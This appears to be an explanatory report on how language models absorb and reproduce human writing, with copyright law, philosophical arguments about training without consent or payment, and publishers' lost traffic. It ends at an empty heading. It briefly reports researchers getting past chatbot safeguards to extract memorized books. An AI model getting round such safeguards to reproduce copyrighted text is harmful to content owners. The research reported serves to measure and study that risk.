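# Language Models' Use of Human Writing: Ethics, Incentives and Payment of Content Owners

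## What do language models take from human-written text?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers, the companies and research groups that build these models, get good predictions by adjusting each model using an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including web pages, newspaper articles, forum posts, encyclopedias and books. Many chatbots also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and base the answer on what those pages contain. Either way, some of what people wrote reappears in the model's output, sometimes word for word but more often as a paraphrase or a blend of many sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (Teneva, 2023) calls this content borrowing.

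A text's creator is the person who wrote it, while its content owner is whoever holds the rights, often someone else. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters write, book contracts give publishers many of a novelist's rights, and people who post on a forum accept terms that let the platform use their posts in many ways. Teneva's paper deals with owners and does not separate them from creators. The distinction doesn't affect measurements of how much a model has copied, but it matters a lot for payment, because money that a developer pays to a newspaper reaches the reporter only if a contract or a law requires it.

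### Training, memorization and retrieval

A text can reach a model's output through training, memorization or retrieval, and what remains of the text differs in each case.

To train a model, a developer copies text into a dataset and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. A training program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights encode a probability for every possible continuation of a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example that after "The dog barked at the", a trained model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon".

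In most cases, very little of any particular text survives training. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, described the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion as squeezing 100 terabytes of pictures into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. A file at least 25,000 times smaller than the pictures has no room for the pictures themselves, and much the same is true of text models. A typical article contributes slightly to patterns it shares with thousands of other texts, in grammar, vocabulary and widely reported facts. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build models typically do not know what information a model retains or where in the weights it is stored. The training dataset, however, is an ordinary copy of the text, and the developer may keep it.

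Training leaves much more of some passages in a model's weights, though. The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it normally shrinks fast with length. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that one of Meta's Llama models, given the words leading up to a passage in *The Great Gatsby*, had a 35% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. That probability is too high to be luck, so the weights must hold the passage in some form.

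Memorization is the storage in a model's weights of training text that someone can recover word for word or nearly so. Developers don't choose the passages; memorization is a by-product of training, and is generally more common in larger models and for texts that occur many times in the dataset. Researchers distinguish it from extraction, which is the appearance of the memorized text in an output. The distinction matters in practice because a commercial chatbot may have a filter that blocks a passage the underlying model could reproduce.

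In retrieval, the product searches for pages relevant to a user's question and copies text from them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from that material. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a small system that took the text of the top 50 Google results for a question, split it into pieces of about 1,000 characters, and passed the ten most relevant pieces to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which wrote the answer. Unlike training, retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from the page after answering. The operator may still keep a cached copy, or save the conversation and train on it later.

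Content owners can therefore get credit or payment more easily for retrieval than for training. A retrieval system can identify the pages it fetched, so it can name and link to them. It also has to keep coming back for fresh material, so the owner can block it or ask for a fee. Once a model is trained, its developer needs nothing more from the owner of a text until it trains the next model, and it is hard to work out which texts contributed to a given answer.

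### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas but leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* protects original works fixed in a tangible medium, but not any idea, procedure, system or method of operation in them. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, applies the same rule to facts. A reporter who discovers that a zoo has closed owns the wording of the article but not the news. Writers do not own their style either, so a pastiche of Hemingway that takes none of his sentences, scenes or characters is generally lawful. But changing the words does not always avoid infringement. The US test is substantial similarity, so a near-verbatim copy infringes, and a retelling that follows a novel's scenes and characters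 closely enough can infringe too.

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much was copied, and how the copying affects the market for the original. It also asks whether the use is transformative, meaning it adds a new purpose or meaning to what it copied. In 2015, an appeals court held that Google could scan whole books to build a searchable database and show snippets from them. Developers argue that training is similarly transformative, and US trial courts have so far ruled both ways on whether copying works to train an AI system is fair use. Because fair use depends on the facts of each case, neither a developer nor an owner can be sure beforehand how a court will rule.

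The European Union has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general doctrine of this kind. Two of them, in a 2019 copyright directive, permit text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may do this for scientific research, and owners cannot refuse. Anyone else, including commercial developers, may mine works to which they have lawful access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the web, the owner must make that reservation in a machine-readable form. Only the owner of the rights can opt out, so a reporter whose newspaper holds the copyright cannot opt out separately.

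Memorization raises the question of whether the model itself is a copy of the works in its weights. Late in 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. A London court found that Stable Diffusion did not incorporate copies of Getty Images' photographs. US courts had not decided the point by mid-2026, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright suits, but the prediction does not especially favor them. Under that test, a model that readily outputs a novel contains a copy of it, and everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, which the developer would have to defend as fair use.

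### From quoting to restating

Teneva's paper arranges answers along a scale. At the extractive end, an answer consists of the source's own words, like the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. At the abstractive end, the answer restates the source in new words, usually mixed with material from elsewhere. Search engines have traditionally sat near the extractive end, language models sit well towards the other, and Teneva wanted a way to measure how far along a given model is. Worledge and colleagues later marked five points on much the same scale. If the source is the sentence "the zoo is closed and has not said when it will reopen", and someone asks whether the zoo is open, answers at the five points might look like this:

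- Extractive: the sentence itself, with a link to the page.
- Quoted: No, the zoo "is closed and has not said when it will reopen".
- Paraphrased, with nothing added or lost: The zoo has shut and has announced no reopening date.
- Entailed, which may drop information but not add any: The zoo is shut at the moment.
- Abstractive, which may add claims from outside the source: The zoo is shut at the moment, but many zoos run live video from their enclosures.

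The standard way to put a number on copying is to count shared words. Teneva used a score called ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts (other words may come in between) and divides its length by the length of the source:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence ÷ words in the source

The zoo sentence has 12 words. The answer "The zoo is closed and has not said when" shares nine of them in order and scores 9/12, or 0.75. The answer "Visitors cannot enter and no opening date has been given" shares only "and" and "has" and scores 2/12, or 0.17. Yet a reader learns much the same from both answers, and arguably more from the second, because the first is incomplete.

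Teneva gives the example of three summaries of a news item about a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington, which scored 0.91, 0.47 and 0.32. ChatGPT wrote the one that scored 0.47, replacing much of the wording but keeping the story. The lowest-scoring summary wrongly gave the day of the cub's public debut as its date of birth. Earlier research also found that summaries closer to the source's wording tended to be more faithful to its content, so pushing for ever more abstractive answers also reduces accuracy.

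Word overlap, then, detects copying fairly well but the reuse of substance poorly. Other measures compare numerical representations of meaning or check whether two texts answer the same questions, but when Teneva wrote, nobody had tested whether any of them matched what owners regard as borrowing. Detecting more than exact copying is hard. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, compared the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with its training text and found copied passages, paraphrased ones, and ones that reused an idea in different words. On labelled test cases, the paper's detector was almost always right when it flagged the reuse of an idea, but it caught only 30% to 41% of instances, so its count of reused ideas in GPT-2's output was a lower bound.

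A developer can also deliberately change how much a model copies. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model had memorized, had a second model paraphrase them, and trained the first to prefer the paraphrases. Before the training, a small Llama model continued 15.6% of test excerpts from books with text that scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L; afterwards it did so for 1.6%. The training did not necessarily remove the passages from the weights. Another version, trained to obey an instruction allowing or forbidding copying, recited public-domain books and poems in 27.5% of tests when copying was allowed and 10.5% when it was forbidden. Chen and colleagues were trying to reduce plagiarism and copyright problems, but a developer could use the same technique to disguise its sources, as Teneva had suggested two years earlier, and an owner who checked such a model for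 copied sentences would find few.

Teneva observed that people who evaluate language models judge whether an answer is relevant, fluent, coherent and true to the source, all of which matter to the user, but don't ask the source's owners how well the answer treats their work. Teneva proposed adding experts to judge whether the answer's similarity to the source is acceptable and whether it credits what it quotes.

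Results from Worledge and colleagues suggest that the omission matters. They had people rate seven systems on four kinds of question. As answers became more abstractive, usefulness ratings rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a citation took up to three times as long. Google's Gemini, with its 2024 citation feature, properly cited 15% of its sentences. The study measured citation for users who want to verify an answer, so it provides no direct evidence of owners' views. Still, a developer that optimises only for user ratings will move towards answers whose sources are hardest to recognise and least likely to get credit.

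### How much text models memorize

In court, authors have described language models as giant copying machines, and developers have answered that the weights hold only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues tested both descriptions on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but a few books were in the weights almost in full. For three models with Books3 in their training data, the table gives the share of each of two novels that lay within passages the model would reproduce exactly at least once in 100 attempts.

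| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized roughly 0.6% of Books3, averaged over random passages, but it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, which is in that dataset. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, researchers got the model to generate the entire book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. This contrast between the average and individual books explains how both sides can cite true numbers in suits like the one brought against Meta by Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, and other authors.

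Popularity partly explains which books models memorize, since the Internet is full of quotations from famous books, but developers' choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Removing duplicates from the training data is one known way to reduce memorization. The researchers picked half of the 200 books at random and chose the other half partly for fame and partly because their authors were suing, so the study does not give a memorization rate for books in general. It does suggest that a payment scheme tied to recoverable text would pay J. K. Rowling's publishers but pay Kadrey almost nothing, although Meta trained on both writers' books.

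Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots, all since superseded, in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from the other two. Across the 11 copyrighted books in the study, most attempts recovered 10% or less. Each result comes from a single run, and settings differed between models, so the results show that extraction was possible but can't be used to rank the companies.

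Figures like these are probably too low, because many count only exact matches. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly from one open model, OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences such as a changed word or comma.

Looser counting, however, can badly overstate memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models, after some additional training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this figure includes any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt of the book. Runs that short can easily match by chance, and the customary minimum for claiming memorization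 is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 pairings of a book with a model, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported coverage between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper grants that the paper also found long memorized passages, the longest of about 460 words. Cooper co-authored the competing studies and is hardly neutral, but the objection is hard to get around. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not test books too recent for the models to have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

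Cooper also insists that memorization and extraction are separate from market substitution, in which someone uses a copy instead of buying the original. Scattered fragments of a novel cannot replace it, and even a near-complete extraction may be poor value. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude, far more than the book's price, though they extracted three quarters of it from Gemini for $2.44.

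A text can also substitute for the original without sharing its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered none of it by their measure. The model instead retold the novel's opening. The retelling kept the doomed knight facing pale creatures in a snowy wood, but the researchers could not find its sentences in the book. They saw similarities in plot, theme and character for every book and all four models they tested, but did not try to measure them.

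## Is it wrong to train on people's writing without asking or paying?

A court's ruling on fair use doesn't settle whether training is fair to writers, because the law can permit wrongs and forbid harmless acts. Philosophers who have debated the moral question have mostly written about artists and image generators, because illustrators were among the first to protest, but nearly all their arguments apply to text too.

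Suppose a blogger writes about repairing old radios. A developer copies the posts into a training dataset, and the posts make the resulting model very slightly better at explaining electronics. The model never quotes them, and the blog loses no readers. Reproduced text and lost income are the two easiest grounds for complaint, and neither applies here, so if the developer has wronged the blogger, the wrong must be the use itself. Most people whose writing is in a training dataset are probably more like this blogger than like a bestselling novelist.

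### Labour and ownership

Artists often call image generators theft. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, concludes that the theft is of labour. It can't be a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Goetze also rejects plagiarism as the main charge, because generators rarely reproduce a whole training image and, although many users imitate living artists' styles, plenty don't. One protester compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers, who make good bread from it while the farmer gets nothing.

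To back this up, Goetze turns to John Locke, the 17th-century English philosopher who derived property from work. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, and therefore their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free to all, such as language, ideas and old stories, owns the result.
3. Nobody may use what someone else owns without permission.
4. Developers use people's works for training without permission.

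Developers therefore wrong the owners. The developers add plenty of labour, but that doesn't excuse them, just as baking a cake doesn't excuse a thief for stealing the grain. Goetze also applies the argument to ChatGPT and other text generators, and it fits the blogger, who worked on the posts and was never asked for permission.

Philosophers have long disputed premise 2, but premise 3 is the bigger problem here. It is plausible for grain, because only one person can eat it. But the owner of a text still has it whatever others do with it, and people constantly use one another's writing without asking. Another radio enthusiast might read the blog, learn to replace a capacitor and open a repair shop. If premise 3 holds for published texts, that reader is a thief, and so is nearly every writer who has learned from another. Goetze recognizes this problem and has two main replies.

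One argument against training without permission is about expectations. Artists share their work knowing and accepting that other artists will learn from it. They hadn't accepted mass collection by developers, and until recently most of them didn't know it was happening. Goetze compares them to people who gave Facebook personal details to keep up with friends, which the company then used to target advertisements. If no accepted practice covers a use, anyone who wants to use the work that way has to ask. Secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if the copier puts them to good use.

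This reply works for the blogger, at least for posts written before training on web pages was common knowledge. But it changes the argument considerably, because the wrong is now a breach of expectations and the labour hardly matters. Training on a post that took ten seconds to write would be just as wrong as training on one that took a month. Expectations also change, and anyone who starts a blog in 2026 can guess that developers will collect it. Guessing this doesn't mean accepting it, just as knowing about pickpockets doesn't mean consenting to theft. Still, the argument now depends on what writers accept, which is a matter of fact and may differ between groups of writers.

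The other reply is about scale. Locke let people take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Generators work so fast and so cheaply that they crowd human artists out of the market, even though they don't use pictures up, and the profits go to large technology companies. Goetze adds a principle from the political philosopher John Rawls, that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. This may well be a sound complaint, but it concerns what happens to artists as a group, and it would apply equally to a generator trained entirely on out-of-copyright works, if the pictures were as good. It also gives the blogger no grounds to object, because the blogger has lost nothing. Goetze more or less concedes the point by saying that royalties would leave the injustice in place, since artists would still lose their livelihoods.

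### The comparison with human influence

In *Is AI art theft?*, Shoemaker (2024) rejects the charge of theft and argues that artists instead have three separate complaints: generators take their customers, developers free-ride on their work, and artists have lost control of their own styles.

Writers do lose customers to language models, a harm called economic displacement, but weavers also lost customers to power looms, and few people think the loom makers stole from them. It's hard to see why people whose work happens to be covered by copyright deserve more protection from machines than other workers.

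Shoemaker addresses free-riding by comparing copyrights with patents. A US patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling the invention, so it is hard to get. The invention must be new, useful and non-obvious, and only 55.8% of applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something down, and mainly forbids copying. A right to control every valuable use of a text would be as broad as a patent and as easy to get as a copyright. Novelists would then need licences from every novelist who had influenced them, and most would pay the owners of big catalogues more than they earned from their own influence.

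The complaint about style has the same problem, because a right over a style would also restrict human imitators. Passing off a machine's picture as a particular artist's work is wrong, but the wrong is in the false attribution, which training a model doesn't require.

A few writers accept the consequence that Shoemaker finds absurd. Fitas (2025), in *The Author Is Sovereign*, holds that authors should have full control over their work by default, with no fair use unless they agree to it. This view is consistent and would give the blogger a clear right to refuse, but it would also require reviewers to get a novelist's permission before quoting from the novel.

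Shoemaker also assumes that a generator contains no copies of the works it learned from. On this view, it is like a visitor who walks around the sculptures in the Louvre, notes down their heights, materials and curves, and sells the notebook to a sculptor. This assumption is not true of all language models. Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* from one of Meta's models, so that model contains a copy by any ordinary standard. The training dataset also holds full copies.

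However, Shoemaker's main claim, that an owner who can't forbid people to learn from a work has no good reason to forbid machines to do so, doesn't depend on what the weights contain. If a model has memorized a book, the author has a complaint even on Shoemaker's view of copyright, because the developer has copied the book. A person who memorizes a novel wrongs nobody unless they sell recitals, but a developer who releases weights containing the novel is distributing copies. The copies in the dataset are a harder case. A web browser also copies a page to display it, and nobody minds, so a copy made for some other use seems wrong only if that use is wrong. Measurements of memorization therefore don't weaken Shoemaker's argument in the blogger's case.

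Shoemaker dismisses a right against AI training alone as ad hoc, because only a wish to protect one profession could justify it. But Shoemaker also describes a moral difference between human and machine influence. Human artists work slowly, each in a narrow range, and add works that others can learn from, so the practice sustains itself. Shoemaker compares generators to an invasive species that threatens to crowd out native plants, and concludes that governments should spend much more on the arts. If the difference can justify public spending, it might also justify a special right. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes one because AI systems can process so much material. Rules that depend on scale are common. For example, a town can let anybody fish from the pier but require trawlers to buy a licence. The town does this to protect fish stocks, and a right against AI training would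 likewise have to be justified by its effects on writing as a whole, so an individual writer would benefit from it without having been wronged.

### Rights against machines only

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, McIntyre (2026) looks for a right that would stop developers without stopping human readers. Bozenhard (2026) sets out and criticises McIntyre's two arguments in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*.

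McIntyre first supposes that creators have a patent-like right over every use of their work. People may still learn from the work, because their right to freedom of thought outweighs the creator's right. A model has no moral status and hence no such right, so nothing outweighs the creator's. This would answer the objection that a separate rule for machines is ad hoc. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that authorship gives anyone so broad a right.

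The people who build models, and the people who use them to find things out, have freedom of thought. A linguist who counts words in a million blog posts is thinking with the help of a computer, and it would be odd if the bloggers could forbid this because the computer has no rights. A company that sells a chatbot is also using a machine, and its claim is weaker than the linguist's only because it is selling something.

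McIntyre prefers an argument that compares websites to galleries. A gallery may ban photography and still let visitors look at the pictures, and a website's owner may likewise bar the crawlers that collect training data and still let people read. Because this right restricts only one method of copying, it doesn't stop people from being influenced by what they read, and it requires no grand theory of authorship. A blogger has the right if they run the site. But a gallery that posts no sign hasn't banned photography, so the argument shows that developers must respect a refusal, not that they must ask owners who are silent. It supports payment only if the owner charges for crawler access.

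Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to whoever runs the site, who is often not the creator. McIntyre answers that creators can sometimes negotiate. A famous painter may be able to bargain with a gallery, but most artists depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, much as they depend on large platforms. Meta trains models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries its users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who left Instagram over this would lose much of the audience they need to earn a living. If the blogger had published on such a platform, the platform could permit or refuse training as it pleased.

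Bozenhard argues that people differ from models because they are responsible for how they draw on others' work and can give reasons for what they borrow. Critics praise James Joyce for how he used the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and blame plagiarists for taking credit that belongs to somebody else. Bozenhard calls this inspirational responsibility, and argues that creative life depends on it because without it people would stop caring about originality and attribution and would stop trusting one another. AI models aren't persons and, on most philosophers' accounts, can't bear responsibility, so society may restrict their training while leaving human learning alone.

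Even if a model can't bear responsibility for how it uses people's writing, its developer can. Companies choose what to put in a dataset, and people blame them for bad choices. Bozenhard considers this reply but worries that responsibility would then be spread over too many people to mean much. That is a real worry, but it applies to large companies in general. It is also unclear why an inability to bear responsibility should count against training in particular. Search engines and spam filters can't bear responsibility for what they do with the blogger's posts either, and almost nobody thinks they need permission.

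Even if the difference matters as much as Bozenhard thinks, it doesn't give the blogger a right to payment. Responsible borrowers owe their sources recognition and respect, and sometimes an explanation, but they don't usually owe them money. The enthusiast who opened the repair shop owes the blogger thanks at most. Concluding that developers must pay because models can't be responsible requires a further premise, perhaps that those who can't take part in a practice must pay for what they take out of it. Bozenhard doesn't defend one, and the article leaves open what property right could follow from its argument.

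### Whether publishing online is consent

Developers might say that they had permission because the blogger put the posts where anybody could read them. The technology writer John Gruber has defended a similar view, that developers can fairly use public data unless the owner opts out. Mantia (2024) replies in *Training AI* that "public" means free to access, not free to use, and adds that people constantly post things they don't own. If a fan copies one of the radio posts to a forum and doesn't opt out, that doesn't mean the blogger has consented.

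Silence sometimes expresses agreement. If a chair asks whether anyone objects to ending a meeting early and nobody speaks, everybody has agreed. Their silence counts as agreement only because they all knew what it would mean, had a chance to object, and could have done so with little trouble. The blogger's silence about older posts doesn't meet the first condition, since hardly anyone who posted in 2012 had heard of training datasets. Silence about newer posts comes closer. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on how easily an owner can object and whether developers listen.

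In October 2026, Lawenda checked more than 3.4 million websites, ordinary as well as popular, in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for machine-readable refusals of AI training, such as a line in the file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). The share of sites that refused ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in Czechia. These rates are probably somewhat low, because the lists of sites came from a crawler that some owners block. The lists also covered only 13% to 31% of each country's registered domains.

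Most site owners appear to leave the setting at its default, so the lack of a refusal on at least 96% of sites is weak evidence that their owners don't mind. In the study, where a hosting company or shop platform turned the refusal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, but where owners had to turn it on themselves, no more than 2.1% did. In Czechia, a single shop platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of all refusals, and without them the national rate would have been 0.84%. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced the setting in August or September 2026. It's unlikely that thousands of Czech shopkeepers changed their minds about AI at the same time, so these refusals are also weak evidence of what the owners want.

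Other evidence suggests that many people do mind. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favor. Even among 76 people who research or build AI, 64% were against and 31% in favor. Respondents came from mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, mostly in Europe, so the percentages don't describe any national population. Still, the opposition in both groups suggests that writers in general have not tacitly accepted the practice.

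*Don't train your model on my novel* found statements forbidding AI training on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels. These statements probably have no legal force, but they rule out any claim that the novelists consented by staying silent. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images and found that owners express refusal in several ways, not all of which data collectors respect. An objection does little good if the developer doesn't look where the owner put it.

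The argument from tacit consent therefore fails for old posts and for anyone who has refused, and it is weak for the rest. But training without consent isn't necessarily wrong. A stranger does nothing wrong by learning from a blog without the blogger's consent. If Shoemaker is right that training needs no more permission than reading does, developers don't have to show that writers tacitly consented.

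### Exploitation and fair shares

Someone can treat the blogger unfairly without making the blogger worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and points out that both sides may gain from it. A sweatshop worker may be better off with the job and still have a complaint about the pay. Exploitation can also lie in the rules of a whole system rather than in any single transaction. Exploitation therefore looks like a promising charge for writers who can't show that they have lost anything.

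*What exploitation is* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) reports that philosophers and lay people largely agree on what makes a deal exploitative: one side uses its power to secure an unfair advantage. Both groups think this is especially bad when the power comes from an injustice. Developers have power over the blogger in one sense, since they can take the posts without bargaining. But the blogger doesn't need anything from them the way the sweatshop worker needs wages, and is vulnerable mainly because the posts are easy to take. If developers had to respect a refusal, they would lose most of that power. It is harder to show that their advantage is unfair, which requires some idea of a fair share.

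One common argument treats the model as a joint product. Copyhype, a legal blog that sides with copyright owners, says AI companies routinely pay for engineers, chips and electricity but expect the people who supplied the text to provide it for free.

Companies pay for chips, however, because chipmakers won't hand them over otherwise. They pay nothing to the mathematicians whose theorems they use, although a model needs the mathematics as much as the chips. Contributing something necessary to a product doesn't by itself earn anyone a share of the proceeds. Copyhype could answer that chipmakers can insist on payment only because the law protects their property, and that the dispute is over whether writers should be able to do the same. That is a fair answer, but it goes back to arguing from consent instead of joint production, since writers would deserve to be paid because developers would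 have to ask them.

If writers do deserve a share, the cost of the labour behind their writing is a poor guide to how much developers owe them. The Skeptic's *Generative AI is only a threat to writers if they're not paid* cites an April 2025 position paper that priced training text by the time it would take people to write it. Even at very low wages, the text would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as everything else that goes into AI combined. But that figure measures the cost of producing the writing, not what the writing is worth to a model. Karl Marx's theory of exploitation seemed to depend on tying value to labour in this way, an idea economists largely abandoned after the 1870s. A blogger, for example, spent those hours writing for readers, who have already benefited, and the developer's use required no further work.

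Locke, whose theory of property Goetze relies on, had a different view of fair prices. He argued that the just price of a thing is its market price at the place of sale. A merchant may charge more for corn in a famine, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor worth 100 pounds. On this view, a developer cheats the blogger only if it pays less than the posts would fetch in an ordinary market where owners could say no. That price would be very low for one blog among millions. If a developer made a profit of $1 billion on a model and owed a tenth of it to the writers of 10 trillion training tokens, in equal shares per token, a blogger with 200,000 tokens of posts would get $2.

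A text's share of a model's value can be tiny without being zero. A bank clerk who skims a cent from each of 100 million accounts has stolen a million dollars. This comparison can't prove that writers own part of a model's value, because it assumes that the cents belong to the account holders. But it does answer the objection that no single text matters, since the developer could do without any one blog but not without all of them. If writers have a strong claim to payment, they have it collectively, and we can't infer much from it about what the radio blogger in particular is owed.

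### The public's interest in learning

The case for free training is strongest when it's about people rather than companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American online civil liberties group, argues that nobody should need permission to read a web page, by eye or with software, and that if researchers had to license everything they analysed, much valuable work would be too expensive or complicated to do. Perault (2026) defends a similar "freedom to learn", the principle that anyone with lawful access to information may read it, analyse it and build on it, in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault also warns that licensing requirements would hold back startups and leave the market to a few large companies.

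*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains in training datasets, records the claim that humans, "and by extension machines", have a right to read and learn from the open web. Extending the right to machines is the contentious part. A model has no interest in learning, so the right must belong to the people who build and use models. Their interest is serious. Somebody in a village without a repair shop can ask a chatbot why a radio hums. The answer is better because developers could train on radio blogs without tracking down each blogger, and the bloggers lose nothing when the model gets better at this.

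Desai and Riedl (2024), in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, make the legal version of the argument and carry it further than most. They think developers should be free to train on any page that isn't behind a paywall, regardless of its owner's signals or terms of service, because a fair use needs no permission. The blogger could put up a notice forbidding training, and developers could ignore it. This is hard to accept in full as a moral position. It does seems right that owners shouldn't be able to veto the analysis of a page for research, since companies could then forbid critics to study what they publish. But when a business could easily leave the blog out and ignores the notice to improve a product very slightly, it treats the blogger's wishes as worthless, and the public gains almost nothing.

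The interest in learning is also a much stronger argument against a veto than against payment. People have an interest in reading novels, and libraries still buy them. Desai and Riedl would themselves let researchers train on a secure collection of books at modest prices, with a share going to the authors. But they object to charging for every use, which they think would harm future AI research. Finding and paying a blogger who was owed $2 could also cost more than $2, which is a good reason not to make a developer negotiate with each blogger. Having the developer pay a simple charge into a common fund would largely avoid that expense.

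### Consent, payment, credit or help

The arguments about expectations and about a site owner's right to bar crawlers support requiring consent. At a minimum, developers should make refusing easy and leave out the work of people who refuse. Their claim to use posts written before anyone knew that refusing was necessary is weaker. Paying people doesn't make up for ignoring their wishes. Most of the queer and disabled fiction writers studied in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) would have preferred to keep their work out of training altogether, and their objections went beyond money. Creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) often minded more about the use of personal projects than of work they had done for an employer, and payment might not remove the feeling that somebody had misused those projects.

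Consent also has limits. A rule requiring the owner's consent would do little for those workers, one of whom said that the company could do whatever it wanted with employees' code. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) adds that people can agree to training on their personal data but can't meaningfully agree to outputs that nobody can foresee. This matters a good deal for someone who has blogged about an illness, though hardly at all for someone who has written about radio repair.

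If any argument supports paying writers, it is that they are owed a fair share, and that claim is collective and uncertain. The claim is much stronger when a model has memorized a book, because the author can then object to ordinary copying. Bozenhard's account of responsibility calls for crediting writers. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, describes a similar "attribution argument", which holds that creators whose work shaped an output should be identifiable and, where appropriate, paid. That argument doesn't require anyone to stop training, but the blogger would gain little from it, since a list of everyone who shaped a sentence about capacitors might include thousands of names.

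People displaced by these models should get help with lost income, through public arts funding, as Shoemaker suggests, or some other means. The blogger doesn't need that help, but an illustrator who never put a picture online may need it badly, because illustrators can lose customers to image generators whether or not their work was used in training. A scheme that paid only the people whose work was in the dataset would pay this illustrator nothing.

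## Does unpaid reuse weaken the incentive to write and publish?

Many content owners say they are losing readers to AI products. They argue that this will eventually hurt everyone, including AI companies, because there will be less new writing to draw on. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. People who get an answer from a model don't need to visit the pages behind it. The sites then lose advertising income, subscribers or donations, and their owners no longer know how many people read their work. Some owners respond by publishing less or spending less on what they publish. Publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers, but an AI answer may send hardly any.

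A site can lose visits without losing much money, and a writer can lose money and keep writing, so each of these effects needs its own evidence. There is strong evidence that AI answers reduce visits, at least for Google. The evidence on income is patchier, and there is very little direct evidence that people write less because they have lost readers or income.

### Do AI answers replace visits?

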